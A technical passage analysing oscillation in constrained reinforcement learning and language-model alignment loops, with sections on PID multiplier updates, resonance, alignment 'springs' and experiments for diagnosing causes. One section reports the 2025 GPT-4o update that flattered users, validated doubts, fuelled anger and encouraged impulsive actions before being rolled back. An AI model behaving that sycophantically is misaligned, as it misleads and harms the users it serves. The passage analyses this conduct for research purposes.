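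Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Control engineers call the usual multiplier update integral control, because the correction depends on the accumulated error. PID control adds a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. In the equation above, a proportional term of strength p increases the damping from d to d + p. When g = 4 and d = 1, setting p = 3 gives critical damping without slowing the multiplier's response.

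Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the plain multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. In a difficult task with a four-legged robot, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested. The derivative term removed overshoot in another test.

They also observed that the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which they describe as typical of badly tuned integral control. But u′ = g x produces this lag whatever makes the cost oscillate, so the lag does not identify the cause. The effect of the proportional term is better evidence that the multiplier matters, although extra damping would also shrink an oscillation driven from outside.

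PID control proved less dependable in later work. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) reports that training remains sensitive to the PID coefficients. These results are consistent with the oscillator equation but suggest that its coefficients change during training, so a gain that damps oscillation early may work poorly later.

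### Adaptive penalties in language models

Safety-constrained RLHF has the same structure. The policy maximises a helpfulness reward, a multiplier enforces a limit on a learned measure of harm, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its reference. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method as alternating between approximate policy optimisation and multiplier updates. The paper proposes optimistic updates, which use the same kind of extrapolation that damps rotation in preference games.

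There is much less direct evidence of oscillation in language models than in robots. *RedRFT* (2025) warns that a badly chosen multiplier learning rate causes severe oscillation in language-model fine-tuning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots a multiplier over 20 training steps. The multiplier rose while the cost exceeded the threshold and fell once the cost dropped below it.

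One rise and fall does not establish that a loop is underdamped. In the example with g = 0.25, suppose the multiplier starts at its correct final value while the cost is still one unit too high. The multiplier then rises until time 2 and falls back, even though the damping ratio is exactly 1. A second rise would be stronger evidence that the loop is underdamped.

The KL penalty can adapt too. The trainer sets a target for the policy's divergence from its reference, raises the KL weight while the divergence is above the target, and lowers it while the divergence is below. For a policy near its reference, the divergence at the optimum is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the weight, so raising the weight by 1% reduces the divergence by about 2%.

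Let d be the rate at which the divergence approaches its optimum under a fixed weight. Suppose the trainer changes the logarithm of the weight at c times the relative excess over the target. The stiffness is then 2cd, and

ζ = √(d/(8c))

The divergence overshoots whenever c exceeds d/8. If it closes 2% of the gap per optimiser step (d = 0.02), any c above 0.0025 causes overshoot. With c = 0.01, the damping ratio is 0.5, the first overshoot is 16% of the initial gap, and a full cycle takes about 360 steps. A run of a thousand steps could test this prediction if the trainer first measured d with a fixed weight.

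None of these language-model results includes a measured, sustained oscillation in a full-size model, and Ghosh and colleagues did not see one in their GRPO runs either. This is only weak evidence that large models don't oscillate, because the low learning rate in the GRPO runs should prevent oscillation and the 20 steps in the multiplier plot may cover only a fraction of a cycle.

### Following a moving target

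A loop can also oscillate because something outside it does. User demand might vary with the season, or a developer might alternate between two kinds of training data. Consider a first-order loop that closes the gap to its target at a rate of 0.3 per round:

x′ = 0.3 (target − x)

If the target completes a cycle every 12 rounds and x updates continuously, x swings half as far as the target and lags behind it by two rounds. (If x updates once per round, it swings 57% as far and lags by 2.4 rounds.) With continuous updating, the swing of x is the target's swing multiplied by 0.3/√(0.3² + ω²), where ω is the target's angular frequency (2π divided by the period). This factor is below 1 at every frequency, so the loop cannot amplify the target's swings.

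A second-order loop can resonate, swinging further than the target when the target oscillates near the loop's natural frequency. The table compares the first-order loop with a lightly damped second-order loop with a natural period of 12 rounds and a damping ratio of 0.1.

| Target's period | First-order loop: relative swing, lag | Lightly damped loop: relative swing, lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 rounds | 0.28, 1.2 rounds | 0.33, 2.9 rounds |
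| 12 rounds | 0.50, 2.0 rounds | 5.0, 3.0 rounds |
| 24 rounds | 0.75, 2.7 rounds | 1.3, 0.5 rounds |

Resonance of this kind requires a damping ratio below 0.71, so some loops overshoot after a disturbance but never amplify a moving target. Resonance also takes time to build up, and after eight rounds at the resonant period, the lightly damped loop would reach only about a third of its full swing.

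Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, applies this theory to adaptive penalties. The motivating example is an advertising agent that has to spend a fixed budget over a day while traffic and prices rise and fall. The damping ratio depends on how fast the multiplier learns relative to the policy. If the reward's curvature and the cost's sensitivity to the policy both equal 1, then

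ζ = 1/(2√ratio), where ratio = multiplier's step size / policy's step size

Damping is critical when the multiplier learns at 0.25 times the policy's speed, and ζ is 0.05 when it learns 100 times as fast as the policy. Convergence proofs usually assume that the multiplier learns more slowly than the policy. But in the three widely used programs that Baelde checked, the multiplier's default step size is 117 to 167 times the policy's, although the effective ratio may be smaller.

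Finite steps add a stability limit that the continuous equation lacks. With the same two constants equal to 1, Baelde's linear loop becomes unstable if the multiplier's step size exceeds 1, because each correction then comes too late and is too large.

Baelde also identifies a less familiar cause of resonance. A child can swing higher by standing and crouching twice per cycle, which changes the swing's properties instead of pushing it. A penalty loop can resonate similarly when the policy's effect on the cost rises and falls at twice the loop's natural frequency. The multiplier then oscillates at half the driving frequency.

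This happens only if the two updates respond to different versions of the change. The multiplier typically uses the latest measured costs, while the policy uses a learned estimate based on older data. To a first approximation, the mismatch between their relative swings must exceed 4ζ, which is about 0.2 when the ratio is 100.

Baelde tested the theory on a small reinforcement-learning agent that chooses a single number between 0 and 1. The experiment meets the requirement for independent coefficients because Baelde estimated them from runs without driving. Baelde then fixed the predictions before reading the results of the driven runs.

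With a 40% swing in the cost's sensitivity, the multiplier locked to half the driving frequency in all ten runs at a ratio of 100 and in none at a ratio of 10. With an 80% swing, it did so at the predicted frequency in nine of ten runs at a ratio of 10, and in none of 50 at a ratio of 1. When the policy's cost estimate also followed the changing sensitivity, none of 75 runs locked.

The linear model's one failed prediction was that at least six of ten runs with a proportional term would still lock; none did. The driven swings were large enough to push the multiplier to zero, its lower limit, which interfered with the resonance. The failure is informative because the model's coefficients were fixed. A curve fitted afterwards could have hidden the real cause by using a higher damping ratio to match the results.

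Driving may also explain a puzzling result in Stooke and colleagues' robot experiments. As they raised the multiplier's learning rate, the cost oscillations became faster and smaller and eventually disappeared, whereas in the equation without driving, a larger g increases the overshoot. Baelde, who has not repeated the experiment, suggests that reward learning drives the cost at its own frequency, and that a faster multiplier moves the loop's natural frequency away from it.

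The equation allows this. With d = 1 and a periodic push on the cost at ω = 1, the relative size of the cost's swings is 0.80 at g = 0.25, 1.00 at g = 1, 0.32 at g = 4 and 0.07 at g = 16. If the explanation is right, a finer sweep should find the largest swings at an intermediate learning rate. With very fast multipliers, the penalty jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

### Rotation, springs and a rollback

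Cyclic preferences can make a policy rotate among three answers without any inertia, because each round depends only on the current policy. A plot of one answer's share conceals this. In the 80% cycle with α = 0.5, β = 3 and fully on-policy data, the departure e of A's share from one third follows

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.52 e(t−1)

An optimiser with a momentum of 0.52 and a suitable stiffness obeys the same equation. Fitting an oscillator to A's share would therefore give a precise estimate of momentum even though the system has none. The other shares help identify the real mechanism, since A, C and B peak a third of a cycle apart, whereas in a penalty loop the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost.

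*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) uses a different analogy, comparing a model trained on two datasets to two springs in series. The same force acts on both springs, so the weaker one stretches further. The size of a dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence to its stretch. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, further training should disturb the model's fit to the alignment data 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

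Related experiments support a tendency to return. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models with more alignment training perform better at first but deteriorate faster when fine-tuned on opposing data. Larger models decline faster at first and more slowly later.

A first-order return has the same shape, because its speed is proportional to the remaining distance. The springs in the analogy are also explicitly massless, so they would come to rest without ringing. An experiment demonstrating ringing would have to show a model passing its resting point and coming back while the fine-tuning data stayed the same. Unlike a stretched spring, a language model stays where it is until someone trains it again.

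OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 is even further from an oscillator. The release began on April 25, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 28, the company began to restore an earlier version. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

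The short-term feedback may well have pushed the model towards flattery, as it could in any loop that rewards immediate approval. But people noticed the problem, decided when to act and chose the version to restore. A rollback loads a saved model, so it restores a previous state exactly and cannot overshoot. One reversal is also not enough to estimate a period or a damping ratio.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes plans to refine training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Those changes could have overshot and made later models too blunt. If the next correction had then brought flattery back, the releases would have begun to resemble an oscillation. Confirming an oscillation would require running the same sycophancy test on many releases and recording what developers changed between them.

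### Separating the causes

Changing one setting at a time can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same curve.

| Suspected cause | Change | Expected result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | refresh the sampling policy at every step | swings disappear |
| Optimiser momentum | remove momentum and keep the overall learning speed the same | overshoot disappears |
| Cyclic preferences | halve the on-policy share | cycle lengthens and dies out faster |
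| Moving target | double the target's period | oscillation's period doubles |
| Adaptive penalty | freeze the multiplier near its average value | swings die out |

The period of an oscillation is usually a better clue to its cause than the size of the swings, because many changes weaken the update, which shrinks the swings whatever the cause. For example, the 80% cycle with α = 0.5 and β = 5 repeats every six rounds at a nearly constant size. Halving the on-policy share should lengthen the cycle to about nine rounds and shrink it by a third per round. If the period stayed at six rounds and the developer's data schedule also repeated every six rounds, the schedule would be the more likely cause.

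In these tests, refreshing the sampling policy more often also changes how many updates the trainer makes on each batch. Lowering the on-policy share brings in answers from another source, which may differ in quality as well as in how they respond to the policy. Repeating each setting with several random seeds shows whether a difference exceeds the usual variation between runs.

A developer can predict the period of oscillations caused by an adaptive penalty before seeing any. Suppose that when the penalty multiplier is held fixed, the penalized quantity closes 5% of the remaining distance to its resting level each step, and that raising the multiplier by 1 lowers this level by 2 units. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.1, the stiffness g is 0.1 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The damping ratio is then 0.25 and a cycle takes about 65 steps. An observed period of 300 steps would be evidence that the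 multiplier is not the cause, even if a fitted oscillator matched the curve perfectly.

Several causes can also act together. A moving target may cause oscillation in a penalty loop that would otherwise settle, and lag reduces the damping of a loop that already has momentum. Changing each setting alone and then two together would reveal such combinations.

These experiments are practical when a cycle takes a few hundred optimiser steps, but much harder when people supply the preferences. At one round per week, five cycles of a 12-round oscillation take 60 weeks, and each extra setting needs another run that long.
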